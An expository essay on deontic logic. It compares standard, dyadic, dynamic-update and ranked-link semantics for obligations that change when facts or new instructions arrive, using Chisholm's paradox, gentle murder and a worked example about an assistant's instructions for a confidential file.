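# Obligations that change with new instructions: dynamic and defeasible semantics compared

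## How an obligation can change, and why standard deontic logic cannot follow it

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The modern subject starts with a system that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. Philosophers use deontic logic to analyse moral reasoning. Legal theorists and computer scientists use it to represent regulations and the rules that govern groups of interacting agents.

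Obligations change in practice, though much of deontic logic treats them as fixed. Loewer and Belzer (1983) write in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that "[o]bligations change with time", and they use their own paper as an example. They had an obligation to finish it by 1 August 1981, until the editor extended the deadline. People also break obligations and then owe an apology or a repair, or learn a fact that makes an earlier instruction the wrong one to follow. Logicians have developed two main kinds of system to model such changes. Update systems treat an instruction or a new fact as something that alters the agent's state, while defeasible systems keep a set of rules with exceptions and work out again what follows. Both were developed in response to problems with standard deontic logic, an older and much simpler system.

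### The standard system

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, O, to propositional logic. Op means "it ought to be that p". A proposition p is defined as forbidden if O¬p holds and as permissible if it does not. Two axioms and a rule govern the operator.

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- Axiom D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
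- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op.

The semantics behind the axioms uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, and Op is true at a world if p is true in all of them. K and necessitation follow from this definition alone. D holds because every world in the models must also have at least one ideal alternative, and p and ¬p cannot both be true in the same world.

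K and necessitation together make every logical consequence of an obligation obligatory. One result is Ross's paradox, in which "you ought to mail the letter" entails "you ought to mail or burn the letter". Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) write in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* that logicians typically attribute this to how "or" works in natural language. Broken obligations are harder to dismiss, because an agent who has already done something wrong is choosing among bad outcomes. The system only sorts worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, so it cannot rank one bad outcome above another.

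### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm made the difficulty famous in 1963 with a story about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is an obligation that applies once another has been violated. Such obligations are common in law and morals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists the guilty man who should confess and the late borrower who must pay a fine. The four sentences about Jones look consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A decent translation into logic should preserve both features.

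Here h means "Jones goes to help" and t means "Jones tells them he is coming". Sentences 1 and 4 can only be written as Oh and ¬h. For the other two, the standard system has only the material conditional, p → q, which is false only when p is true and q is false. The operator O can apply either to the whole conditional or to q alone. That gives four combinations for the two sentences, and Won (2021) goes through all of them in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*.

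| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | Inconsistent |
| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | Sentence 4 entails sentence 2 |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | Sentence 1 entails sentence 3 |
| h → Ot | O(¬h → ¬t) | Both entailments hold |

The first combination is closest to the English. O(h → t) and Oh together give Ot by axiom K. ¬h → O¬t and ¬h together give O¬t. But Ot and O¬t cannot both hold under axiom D.

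The other three translations avoid the contradiction, but each makes at least one sentence follow trivially from another. A material conditional with a false first half is true whatever its second half is, so ¬h implies h → Ot, but it also implies h → O¬t, "if he goes, he ought not to tell them". Similarly, Oh implies O(¬h → ¬t), because "if he does not go, he does not tell" is trivially true in any world where Jones goes. Oh implies O(¬h → t) for the same reason. Translating sentence 3 as O(¬h → ¬t) therefore misses its point, because Jones's duty to go would then settle both that he should keep quiet if he stays away and that he should speak up if he stays away.

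Dropping axiom D would make Ot and O¬t jointly consistent, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives good reasons against this repair. Both obligations would still follow, although Jones does not seem to be in a dilemma. Worse, together they give O(t ∧ ¬t), and since a contradiction entails everything, every proposition r becomes obligatory.

A second repair puts a necessity operator in front of the conditionals, giving □(h → Ot) and □(¬h → O¬t). This version is consistent, and none of its sentences follows from the others. But Oh and O¬t both hold, so in every ideal world Jones turns up unannounced, which is intuitively not the best outcome. Logicians call this result the pragmatic oddity. A third repair gives primary and secondary obligations separate operators, O₁ and O₂. Pigozzi and van der Torre object that whether an obligation counts as primary can depend on which other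 sentences are present, and that each further level of wrongdoing would need another operator.

### Ranking worlds instead of sorting them

From the late 1960s several logicians, among them Bengt Hansson, David Lewis and Bas van Fraassen, replaced the division into ideal and non-ideal worlds with an ordering from better to worse, an idea taken from the theory of rational choice. Their two-place, or dyadic, operator O(x|y) expresses the obligation to bring about x if y holds, in notation copied from conditional probability. O(x|y) is true if x holds in all the best worlds where y holds. The ordering must be reflexive and transitive, and if y is true in some world, there must be best worlds where y holds. A plain obligation Ox becomes O(x|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology and so adds no condition.

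Jones's predicament now has a natural model. One ordering that works is

h ∧ t > h ∧ ¬t > ¬h ∧ ¬t > ¬h ∧ t.

The best worlds overall are h-worlds, so O(h|⊤) is true. The best h-worlds are t-worlds, and the best ¬h-worlds are ¬t-worlds. The two middle worlds could swap places in the ranking without affecting this. Sentences 1 to 3 are consistent and independent, and adding ¬h to them does not produce a contradiction.

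The operator achieves this by giving up the principle of strengthening of the antecedent. O(x|y) no longer implies O(x|y ∧ z), because the best worlds where y and z both hold may be much worse than the best y-worlds. That seems right for Jones. He tells his neighbours in the best worlds overall, but among the worlds where he stays at home, those where he doesn't tell them are better.

### Two kinds of detachment

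In the dyadic translation, the fact that Jones does not go (sentence 4) has no effect on the three obligations. An agent wants to derive an unconditional conclusion about what to do from conditional obligations, and there are two ways to do this.

*Factual detachment* lets us infer "ought x" from "if y, ought x" and the fact y. It gives "Jones ought not to tell them" from sentences 3 and 4. *Deontic detachment* lets us infer "ought x" from "if y, ought x" and "ought y". It gives "Jones ought to tell them" from sentences 1 and 2. A system with axiom D and both rules therefore makes Chisholm's sentences inconsistent again, even if it uses a dyadic operator.

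Both rules are hard to give up. *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts* (Willer 2014) points out that a conditional obligation would have little practical force if it never detached when its condition came true, and that without deontic detachment nobody could work out what several obligations jointly require. The ranking semantics keeps deontic detachment and loses factual detachment. If the best worlds are h-worlds and the best h-worlds are t-worlds, then the best worlds are t-worlds. But the actual world, where Jones stays at home, need not be among the best, so a plain "ought" does not follow from what holds in the best ¬h-worlds. Jones therefore still ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, even though he is staying at home. Won finds this deeply unsatisfactory, and it is hard to disagree.

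Loewer and Belzer conclude that Lewis's version of the ranking semantics cannot express what someone actually ought to do. They read O(x|y) as only a prima facie obligation, which gives a reason to do x when y holds but may be outweighed by some further fact. They contrast it with a system by Azizah al-Hibri which, unlike Lewis's, keeps factual detachment, and whose semantics picks out the best worlds *achievable* from the actual one. *On Chisholm's paradox (1973)* contains a similar idea, that what people ought to do depends on the best world they can get to from where they are, not on a perfect world. This gets Jones's present duty right, but Loewer and Belzer object that al-Hibri's system leaves no room for the actual obligation he had earlier, to tell his neighbours to expect him.

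Their remedy is to assign times to the obligations. While Jones can still go, he ought to go and to tell; once it is settled that he will not go, he ought to stay silent. The two conclusions concern different times, so they do not conflict. This is surely part of the truth, but it does not cover every case. In 1996, Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot devised a version in which time plays no role. A holiday cottage has three rules: there must be no dog; if there is no dog, there must be no warning sign; and if there is a dog, there must be a sign. When there is a dog, the owner is breaking a rule that is still in force, and at that same moment there ought to be a sign.

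José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried another approach in 2002, using separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. In their system, a conditional obligation detaches as an actual one only when its condition is fixed and the agent can still either do or not do what is required. The Jones in the example ideally ought to go and tell, but actually ought to keep quiet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which obligation is supposed to guide action. Both cannot guide it, because Jones cannot both tell and keep quiet. The condition about what is fixed and what remains open still looks sound when checked against the cases, even if one rejects the two operators.

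### Monotonicity

A logic is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion, so whatever follows from φ₁, …, φₙ still follows from φ₁, …, φₙ, φₙ₊₁. Classical logic and standard deontic logic are monotonic. The dyadic logic is too, so adding the premise that Jones is not going cannot remove the conclusion "he ought to tell them".

Suppose an agent rightly concludes in the morning that she ought to do x. At noon she learns one more fact and rightly concludes that she ought not to do x. In a monotonic logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so her morning conclusion still follows and contradicts the new one. She could deny that she ever had the first obligation or that she has the second, but then there is no change to model. Willer takes the remaining option and rejects monotonicity, which lets him keep both kinds of detachment.

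An account of changing obligations has to give up monotonicity in the consequence relation, in the conditional, or in the step from one moment to the next. With dated obligations, the logic itself can stay monotonic, because "ought at nine" and "ought at noon" are different formulas and can both hold. But to carry the nine o'clock obligation forward to ten, the agent must assume that nothing relevant has happened in between, and she has to drop that assumption when something does. With a dyadic operator, the conditional is nonmonotonic, since O(x|y) may hold while O(x|y ∧ z) fails.

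### Norms and ought-judgments

"Jones ought to go" can express either a norm or an ought-judgment. A *norm* is a standing rule or instruction that requires, forbids or permits something, and it can stay in force when broken. An *ought-judgment* is a conclusion about what the agent should do now, drawn from norms and facts. Won gives the example of jury service. Jane has a duty to serve when the court calls her, but she was once the victim of a similar crime and doubts that she can be objective, so she reasonably judges that she ought not to serve this time. The norm remains in force even though her judgment goes against it. Won bases a solution to Chisholm's paradox on this distinction.

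An older reason for separating the two is that a command such as "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, so it is unclear how it could be a premise or a conclusion in a logic whose sentences are true or false. Philosophers call this Jørgensen's dilemma. *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) explains the usual answer, which is that the logic concerns statements *about* norms. For example, "according to the norms, John ought to leave the room" is a true or false description of the situation. Such a description still differs slightly from an ought-judgment, because it can be true of a norm that John can no longer comply with.

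The formulas of the standard system stand for conclusions of this sort, and its models leave out the norms behind them. That may be a tolerable simplification for a fixed code of conduct, but it becomes a serious gap once someone wants to withdraw an instruction, because the instruction is not in the model.

### Three instructions and five changes

A small example brings the difficulties together. A manager gives an assistant three instructions about a confidential file:

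1. Do not send the file (¬s).
2. If the auditor asks, send it (s if a).
3. If you send it, encrypt it (e if s).

Here e means only that the file is encrypted, which can be true even if the file is never sent. If nothing else happens, the assistant ought to withhold the file. Then one of five things changes.

1. *The auditor asks.* Most people would say that the assistant ought now to send the file, encrypted, and does nothing wrong by sending it.
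2. *The assistant sends the file although the auditor has not asked.* Instruction 1 is broken but still in force. If encryption is still possible, the assistant ought to encrypt.
3. *A later message from the manager reads "send it".* It conflicts head-on with instruction 1, and it does not mention instruction 1. The manager may have changed her mind, or forgotten.
4. *The manager withdraws instruction 2.* If the auditor has already asked, the obligation to send should presumably lapse.
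5. *Someone asks, and it is unclear whether that person is the auditor.* Sending the file to an impostor and refusing the real auditor are both mistakes.

The first two changes add facts, the third adds a norm, the fourth removes one, and the fifth leaves the assistant unsure which facts to add. Monotonicity can therefore fail when facts are added or when norms are added. *Detachment in Normative Systems* (Parent and van der Torre, 2017) lists factual monotony and norm monotony as separate, optional properties of a system that reasons about norms.

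Standard deontic logic fails at the first change. If instruction 2 is formalized as a → Os, then Os follows once the auditor asks, and axiom D makes this inconsistent with O¬s from instruction 1. If it is formalized as O(a → s), then O¬s and axiom K give O¬a, meaning that it ought to be that the auditor does not ask. The second change raises the same problems as the Jones example. If the new instruction is formalized as s → Oe, an assistant who has sent the file ought both to keep it back and to encrypt it. If it is formalized as O(s → e), it already follows from O¬s alone, and so does O(s → ¬e).

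The dyadic versions, O(¬s|⊤), O(s|a) and O(e|s), are consistent, but they also have an odd consequence if it is possible for the auditor to ask. If she asked in one of the best worlds, that world would also be among the best a-worlds, so the assistant would send the file there, contrary to instruction 1. The auditor therefore asks in none of the best worlds, and her asking counts as a departure from the ideal. Parent and van der Torre call this inference pattern "forbidden conflict" and describe a case that suits it, in which a woman leaves a coffee machine on so that the risk of a disaster will excuse her from a party she promised to attend. She did wrong by leaving it on, whereas an auditor does nothing wrong by asking for a file.

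The dyadic logic is also too weak. When the auditor asks for the file, the assistant ought to send it, since O(s|a) holds, but O(e|a) does not follow. Instruction 3 concerns only the best worlds in which the assistant sends the file. Extending it to the lower-ranked worlds in which the auditor has also asked requires strengthening of the antecedent, the principle that was dropped to handle Jones's case.

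### Two strategies

One strategy is to change the agent's state. An *information state* is the set of possible worlds compatible with what the agent takes for granted. A *deontic state* adds an ordering or ranking that records which worlds are better by the norms issued so far. An *update* is the operation by which a sentence changes one state into another. For example, the news that the auditor has asked removes the worlds in which she has not, and the instruction to encrypt may lower the ranking of worlds in which the file is sent unencrypted. A state *accepts* a sentence if updating with it changes nothing, and on some versions an "ought" is a test of this kind. In the deontic update systems that Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan developed in the late 1990s, no later update of the same sort can undo a fact once it is learned. This suits a file that has already been sent much better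 than an instruction that is withdrawn or a caller who turns out not to be the auditor.

The other strategy is to keep the existing norms and recompute what follows from them. The agent has a set of rules, some with exceptions, and a priority ordering that settles which of two conflicting rules prevails. When a fact or an instruction arrives, the agent adds it to the set and recomputes its conclusions, and an earlier conclusion may no longer be among them. Withdrawing an instruction looks easy, since the agent can delete the rule and recompute. Violation is harder to handle. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe what logicians call the drowning problem, in which an obligation disappears from the conclusions as soon as someone breaks it. Once the assistant has sent the file, "do not send it" may no longer follow, and then nothing in the output distinguishes an assistant who broke instruction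 1 from one who had the auditor's request as an excuse.

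## Oughts as tests on what is known

Update semantics began as a theory of meaning for ordinary language. Veltman (1996), in *Defaults in update semantics*, proposed that to know what a sentence means is to know how it changes the information state of anyone who accepts it. On the older view, it is to know when the sentence is true. Veltman writes σ[φ] for the result of updating the state σ with the sentence φ. An agent who knows nothing starts with the set of all possible worlds, and each fact she learns can shrink it. If no worlds remain, she has tried to accept something that contradicts what she already took for granted.

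For plain facts this gives the same results as the older view, but the two differ on "might". Learning that it might be raining does not rule out any world. Veltman thinks it makes no sense to speak of the worlds where it might be raining, because what might be the case depends on what the agent knows. He therefore treats "might" as a test. If σ contains at least one world where it rains, σ passes and stays as it is. Otherwise, the result is the empty set.

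With tests, the order of sentences matters. Someone who hears a knock can sensibly think "Maybe it's John" and then "It's Mary", but not then return to "Maybe it's John", because her state no longer contains any worlds where John is at the door.

It is less clear what should happen after a failed test. *Veltman's Epistemic modals*, a short note on this semantics, points out that a conversation surely doesn't end up in the empty state whenever a test fails, and concludes that the semantics needs a further account of how speakers use tests to communicate. Veltman also says that his rules show that a sentence clashes with a state, but not how to revise the state. A semantics that treats "ought" as a test lacks the same accounts of communication and revision.

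### Willer's update rules

Willer's 2014 system extends this approach to obligation. Dowell, in *Deontic Modal Expressions*, a survey of the field, counts it among the main rivals to Angelika Kratzer's standard semantics, which is a version of the ranking approach. Willer builds on Veltman's "might" but not on his later treatment of default rules, because he thinks that a violated norm is not a norm with an exception. The basic rules are these:

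- Atoms: σ[p] contains the worlds in σ where p is true.
- Negation: σ[¬φ] = σ − σ[φ]. It removes whatever an update with φ would keep.
- Conjunction: σ[φ ∧ ψ] = σ[φ][ψ]. Update with φ, then with ψ.
- Might: σ[◇φ] = σ if σ[φ] is not empty, and ∅ otherwise.
- If: σ[φ ⇒ ψ] = σ if σ[φ] accepts ψ, that is, if σ[φ][ψ] = σ[φ], and ∅ otherwise.

The rule for "if" follows Frank Ramsey's idea that we evaluate a conditional by supposing its first half and checking whether we would then accept its second. Willer's rule for "and" differs from Veltman's, which intersects σ[φ] and σ[ψ]. The difference has no effect in Veltman's language, because "might" can only stand at the front of a whole sentence. In Willer's language, updating a state that leaves the weather open with "it might not be raining, and it is raining" can leave a nonempty state, but reversing the two halves gives the empty set.

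Interpreting "ought" requires information about what the norms favour. Willer represents this information with a *deontic context* d, which assigns each state σ a set d(σ) of best worlds. The context has to meet three conditions.

- Success: d(σ) ⊆ σ. The best worlds are among those the agent still considers possible.
- Consistency: if σ is not empty, neither is d(σ). This does the work of axiom D.
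- Uniformity: if d(σ) ⊆ τ and d(τ) ⊆ σ, then d(σ) = d(σ ∪ τ) = d(τ). If two states each contain the other's best worlds, they have the same best worlds, and so does their union.

The simplest way to get such a context is to use an *ordering source*, a set of propositions that should be true according to the norms. One world is better than another if it satisfies every proposition in the source that the other satisfies, and at least one more. A world in σ is among the best if no other world in σ is better. Unlike the ranking in Jones's case, this ordering can leave two worlds incomparable. Willer also allows contexts whose ranking depends on what the agent knows, and uses them to address a puzzle about trapped miners.

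The rule for "ought" is then another test: σ[Oφ] = σ if φ holds in every world in d(σ), and ∅ otherwise. Here φ has to be a plain factual sentence, so one "ought" cannot contain another.

The definition of validity also changes. An argument is valid if every state, once updated with the premises in order, accepts the conclusion. Willer thinks of this as preserving commitments, whereas the classical definition preserves truth. Veltman lists this commitment-preserving definition second of three, and notes that arguments valid in this sense stay valid when we add premises at the start. Adding a premise at the end can make them invalid.

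### Detachment and the loss of an obligation

Factual detachment is almost immediate. Updating any state σ with φ ⇒ Oψ and then with φ produces a state that accepts Oψ. If σ fails the conditional's test, the result is the empty set, which accepts everything. If σ passes, the first update leaves it unchanged and the second produces σ[φ], which accepts Oψ because that is what the test checks.

The proof of deontic detachment is slightly longer. Suppose σ passes the tests for φ ⇒ Oψ and Oφ. Since σ accepts Oφ, φ holds in all the best worlds of σ, so σ[φ] contains them all. By Success, the best worlds of σ[φ] are in σ[φ], and therefore in σ. Each state contains the other's best worlds, so by Uniformity the two states have the same best worlds. Since σ accepts φ ⇒ Oψ, ψ holds in the best worlds of σ[φ]. It therefore holds in the best worlds of σ, and σ accepts Oψ.

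For Chisholm's story, Willer uses the ordering source {h, h → t, ¬h → ¬t}. There are four worlds to consider.

| World | Jones goes | Jones tells | Propositions satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | h, h → t, ¬h → ¬t |
| w2 | yes | no | h, ¬h → ¬t |
| w3 | no | yes | h → t |
| w4 | no | no | h → t, ¬h → ¬t |

While all four worlds are open, w1 ranks above the others, so the state accepts both Oh and Ot. The news that Jones does not go then removes w1 and w2. Of the two remaining worlds, w4 is now the best, because it satisfies everything w3 does and one proposition more. Jones tells nobody in w4, so the state accepts O¬t and no longer accepts Ot. Both kinds of detachment are valid, but only the empty state accepts both Ot and O¬t.

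Willer calls a sentence *persistent* if every state that accepts it would still accept it after losing some of its worlds. "It is raining" is persistent, but "It might be raining" and "Jones ought to tell them" are not, because both are tests on the state as a whole. Whether w4 is one of the best worlds depends on which other worlds remain, and a new fact can remove them. This alone makes the logic nonmonotonic, so Willer doesn't need a special rule for retracting conclusions.

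The conditional h ⇒ Ot is close to the dyadic O(t|h), since a state accepts the conditional if t holds in the best h-worlds in that state. In Willer's system, the news that Jones is staying at home changes which worlds the plain "ought" is about, whereas in the dyadic logic it only adds a true sentence and has no effect on the plain "ought".

### Two repairs

In the system so far, ¬h entails h ⇒ ψ for any ψ. Once we know that Jones is staying at home, supposing that he goes produces the empty set, which accepts everything. So sentence 4 of the story again entails sentence 2, as in two of the standard translations. Willer responds by observing that once we know Mary is not in New York, it sounds wrong to add "if she is in New York, she will meet Alex", because a conditional of this kind presupposes that its if-clause may be true. He therefore gives σ[φ ⇒ ψ] a value only when σ[φ] is not empty.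 When he checks an argument for validity, he ignores any state for which the updates have no value.

On this definition the step from ¬h to h ⇒ Ot is still valid, but only because no one could use it in any state. Willer claims this is enough to explain why the sentences seem independent. A footnote mentions another definition that makes the step invalid but requires a more radical change to the logic of conditionals. That definition looks better if the aim is to show that the sentences really are independent.

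After the news about Jones, deontic detachment remains valid, but the presupposition leaves one of its premises, "if he goes, he ought to tell them", without a value. An awkward side effect is that Chisholm's four sentences are consistent in their original order but not if sentence 4 comes before sentence 2. Willer finds this acceptable and adds that a definition that tries the premises in different orders would avoid it. An agent that learns the facts before the rules seems to need a definition of this kind.

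The other repair concerns Jones's original duty. When w4 is the best remaining world, the basic rule makes the state accept O¬h, so Jones ought *not* to go. This is wrong if he still has a duty that he is violating. Won distinguishes two cases. In the first, going would only have been good, and Jones has missed the last train. In the second, Jones is a firefighter whose job requires him to be there. He ought to keep quiet in both cases, but he still has a duty to go only in the second.

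Willer compares the firefighter's kind of "ought" with the one in "Mary is in New York, but she ought to be in Chicago instead", which makes sense even though nobody doubts where Mary is. He calls this second "ought" non-deliberative because it evaluates the facts instead of taking them as given. Under his revised rule, a state can be tested for Oφ only if it leaves both φ and ¬φ open. To get such a state, we first enlarge σ to the largest state that has the same best worlds. If that state still settles whether φ, we add the worlds most similar to it, step by step, until it doesn't. Then we check whether φ holds in the best worlds of the result.

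After the news about Jones, the state is {w3, w4}, and adding w1 or w2 would change its best worlds. The state leaves open whether he tells his neighbours he is coming, so the rule still gives O¬t, meaning that he ought not to tell them. But the state settles that he does not go, so to test Oh we have to bring back worlds where he does. On the usual view of similarity, that means both w1 and w2. The best world is then w1, so the state also accepts Oh, meaning that he ought to go.

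Willer admits that this pair of conclusions may sound strange. He suggests that saying "Jones ought to go" makes us think of worlds where he might still go, and in those he ought to tell. The strangeness disappears in "Jones ought to go, but since he won't, he ought not to tell them". The definitions support this reply, though he does not spell out how. The test for O(h ∧ ¬t) fails because it too brings back w1, so the state never accepts the pragmatic oddity that Jones ought to turn up unannounced. It does accept O(h ∧ t) alongside O¬t, so this "ought" does not distribute over "and" once the facts settle part of the matter.

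### Gentle murder

The same rule deals with a paradox that James Forrester published in 1984. Jones ought not to murder Smith, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Suppose Jones does murder Smith. By factual detachment, he ought to murder Smith gently. Murdering Smith gently entails murdering him, and in standard deontic logic whatever follows from an obligation is itself obligatory. So Jones ought to murder Smith, which contradicts the premise that he ought not to.

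Let m mean that Jones murders Smith and g that he murders him gently. Willer's ordering source is {¬m, m → g}. At the start, the best worlds contain no murder, and the state accepts both O¬m and O¬g. When the murder becomes a fact, only worlds with a gentle or brutal murder remain. The gentle ones are better, so the state now accepts Og and no longer accepts O¬g. The test for Om has to bring back worlds without a murder. These are again the best, so Om fails and O¬m passes.

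Willer gives up *Inheritance*, the principle that if φ entails ψ, then Oφ entails Oψ, as a general principle, but it still holds in any state where φ might be true and ψ might be false. This explains why "Jones ought not to murder Smith" normally seems to forbid gentle murder too, while nobody infers "he ought to murder Smith" from "he ought to do it gently". It also means that Ross's paradox remains. As long as the agent might mail the letter and might neither mail nor burn it, "you ought to mail it" still entails "you ought to mail or burn it".

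### Does the change belong to the meaning of "ought"?

One can accept these results and still deny that "ought" has a dynamic meaning. Willer discusses a static rival, in which sentences have ordinary truth conditions relative to a world and an information state. It validates deontic but not factual detachment, though factual detachment can still be a reasonable inference because stating a fact changes the context of the conversation. This would fit well with the semantics of Lewis and Kratzer.

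Willer objects that the rival has two notions of consequence that disagree. Suppose Jones stays at home but tells his neighbours he is coming, and we ask whether he is to blame for telling them. By the semantic notion he ought to tell them, but by the pragmatic one he ought not. If the rival blocks the first conclusion by some pragmatic rule, then the dynamic notion explains the case without any help from truth conditions.

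The objection is good, but Willer's revised rule doesn't clearly answer the question about blame either. When we apply it to {w3}, where Jones has stayed at home and told them, we have to bring back worlds where he keeps quiet. If w4 is the most similar to w3, he ought not to have told them, which is the right answer. But w1 and w4 each differ from w3 in one respect. If they count as equally similar, both come back, w1 is the best world, and Jones ought to have told them. The rule needs a similarity ordering on which Jones going is a bigger change than Jones keeping quiet, and the norms don't provide one.

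### The auditor asks

The assistant's three instructions about the confidential file become the ordering source {¬s, a → s, s → e}, where s stands for sending, a for the auditor's request and e for encryption. Willer does not discuss a case like this, so all the results below are new calculations from his definitions.

While it is open whether the auditor will ask, the only worlds that satisfy all three propositions are those where she doesn't ask and the file stays where it is. If she asks, the assistant must violate either ¬s or a → s. The state accepts O¬s, which is right, but it also accepts O¬a, "the auditor ought not to ask", the same odd conclusion that the dyadic versions produced.

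When she does ask, those best worlds disappear. Withholding the file satisfies ¬s and s → e, while sending it encrypted satisfies a → s and s → e. Neither option satisfies everything the other does, so they are incomparable and both count as best. The state accepts that the assistant ought not to send the file unencrypted, but it accepts neither Os nor O¬s, so it does not capture the assistant's duty to send it.

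An ordering source treats "don't send the file" and "if the auditor asks, send it" as equals, though the second is meant as an exception to the first. One remedy is to write the exception into the source by replacing ¬s with ¬a → ¬s, "if the auditor does not ask, do not send". Another is to give a → s priority, so that a world satisfying it ranks above any world that doesn't, and the other two propositions only break ties. This ordering meets Willer's three conditions on a deontic context, although it is not an ordering source in his sense.

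| Norms | Before it is clear whether she asks | Once she has asked |
|---|---|---|
| ¬s, a → s, s → e | O¬s and O¬a | neither Os nor O¬s |
| The same, with priority for a → s | O¬s and O¬a | Os and Oe |
| ¬a → ¬s, a → s, s → e | neither Os nor O¬s | Os and Oe |

Both remedies give the right answer once the auditor has asked, including the duty to encrypt, which the dyadic logic could not derive. Priority leaves the odd O¬a in place. Writing the exception into the rule removes it, but then the assistant has no plain duty to withhold the file until she learns that the auditor hasn't asked. That is tolerable with one exception, but with many she would have to rule out each one before she could conclude that she must withhold the file.

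Under the revised rule for "ought", the state also wrongly accepts Oa, "the auditor ought to ask", once the auditor has asked. A world where the assistant sends the file unencrypted although nobody asked is worse than one where it sends the file encrypted on request. Adding the worse world to the state therefore leaves the best worlds unchanged, so the rule adds it. The enlarged state leaves open whether the auditor asks, but she asks in all its best worlds. The rule thus turns a fact into an obligation, which Willer introduced it to prevent. Neither remedy in the table helps.

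The system works much better when the assistant sends the file although the auditor has not asked for it, a case with the same structure as gentle murder. The state accepts Oe, and O¬s still passes once worlds where she keeps the file are considered again.

In all these cases the facts change what the assistant ought to do while the norms stay the same. The norms also stay the same when an agent is unsure what they require, which Willer allows for by giving each possible world its own ordering source. His example is "If the Dalai Lama is angry, he ought to be angry", which we accept if we assume that he only gets angry when he has a reason. Anger is required in worlds where there is a reason for it and forbidden in the others. Learning that he is angry leaves only worlds where anger is required, so the agent finds out which norms apply without receiving a new one.

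If the manager gives a new instruction, "send it", and the assistant treats her message as Os, the system can only test it against the existing source. Before the auditor asks, the test fails and returns the empty set. To obey the message, the assistant would need a different deontic context, and no update in Willer's system provides one. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) also starts from Veltman's framework, but there an obligation is prescriptive and can itself change the deontic state.

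## Instructions that reorder the options

An instruction can change the ranking of worlds instead of testing a fixed one. *An update semantics for deontic reasoning* (van der Torre and Tan 1999) gives the basic version of such a system, for obligations without exceptions. Two companion papers add exceptions in different ways.

Van der Torre and Tan, in *An Update Semantics for Prima Facie Obligations* (1998), deal with obligations that give way to stronger ones but keep some force, a notion they take from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Someone who has promised to go to a birthday party should miss it if she has to save a drowning child. She still has a prima facie obligation to go to the party, so the situation is not ideal even though she does the right thing. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, which first appeared in 1999, deals with obligations that an exception cancels completely.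 For example, a rule against fences around holiday cottages does not apply to a cottage next to a cliff.

### What the state records

In both versions, a deontic state contains the set W of all worlds, the subset W* of worlds that are still open, and a record of which worlds are better than which. A fact such as "the auditor has asked" removes worlds from W* and changes nothing else. If a fact would remove every world from W*, the result is the absurd state, which accepts every sentence. An instruction changes only the record, and it compares worlds in W, including those the facts have ruled out.

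Because of this division, breaking an instruction cannot remove it. The worlds that Willer had to bring back after a violation never leave W. The result is also the same whether facts or instructions arrive first, which Willer's system does not guarantee.

An instruction has the form oblige(α|β), read "α ought to be done if β is", and oblige α is short for oblige(α|⊤). It must be possible both to comply with an instruction and to violate it. If W contains no world where α and β both hold, or none where β holds without α, the instruction produces the absurd state. This condition applies to W, not W*, so an agent can still receive an instruction that the facts no longer allow her to follow.

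### Links with ranks

In the 1998 version, every ordered pair of worlds, which Van der Torre and Tan call a link, has a rank, R(w₁, w₂). The rank is the strength of the strongest obligation that prefers w₂ to w₁, or 0 if there is none. The numbers only encode an order of strength, and the system never adds them. Every link starts at rank 0.

The instruction oblige(α|β) strengthens the links that lead from β-worlds where the agent fails to comply to β-worlds where she complies. Links in the opposite direction are opposing links, and they have a positive rank if earlier instructions favour non-compliance. For each link that the instruction strengthens, the new rank is

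R′(w₁, w₂) = max(R(w₁, w₂), m + 1),

where m is the lowest rank of any opposing link. If even one opposing link has rank 0, then m is 0 and there is no conflict. If they all have a positive rank, there is a conflict, and the later instruction gets a rank above the weakest of them. A state accepts oblige(α|β) if all the links the instruction would strengthen already rank higher than m, since the update then changes nothing.

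The first two instructions about the confidential file are the ban, "do not send the file" (oblige ¬s), and the auditor rule, "if the auditor asks, send it" (oblige(s|a)). Nothing opposes the ban, so every link from a world where the assistant sends the file to one where she keeps it gets rank 1. The auditor rule affects only links between worlds where the auditor asks. The ban has already given every opposing link there rank 1, so the links from worlds where she keeps the file to worlds where she sends it get rank 2.

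| Link | After the ban | Ban, then auditor rule | Auditor rule, then ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor asks: from sending to keeping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Auditor asks: from keeping to sending | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Auditor does not ask: from sending to keeping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Auditor does not ask: from keeping to sending | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the ban and then the auditor rule, the state accepts both instructions. It no longer accepts oblige(¬s|a), "if the auditor asks, do not send it", which it accepted after the ban alone. It accepts the ban because some of the ban's opposing links, such as those between worlds where the auditor does not ask, still have rank 0.

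In the reverse order, nothing opposes the auditor rule when it is given, so its links get rank 1. The ban then also gets rank 1, because it applies to all worlds and many of its opposing links have rank 0. Sending and keeping are now tied if the auditor asks, and the state no longer accepts the auditor rule. The manager can break the tie by repeating the auditor rule, which raises its links to rank 2 by the same formula. Repeating the ban after that changes nothing, since the state already accepts the ban.

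The formula never lowers a rank. A later instruction can outrank an earlier one but cannot delete it, so the system has no update for "forget what I said about the auditor". Van der Torre and Tan suggest using the rank ∞, which no update can change, for obligations that allow no exceptions.

### Worlds that count as exceptional

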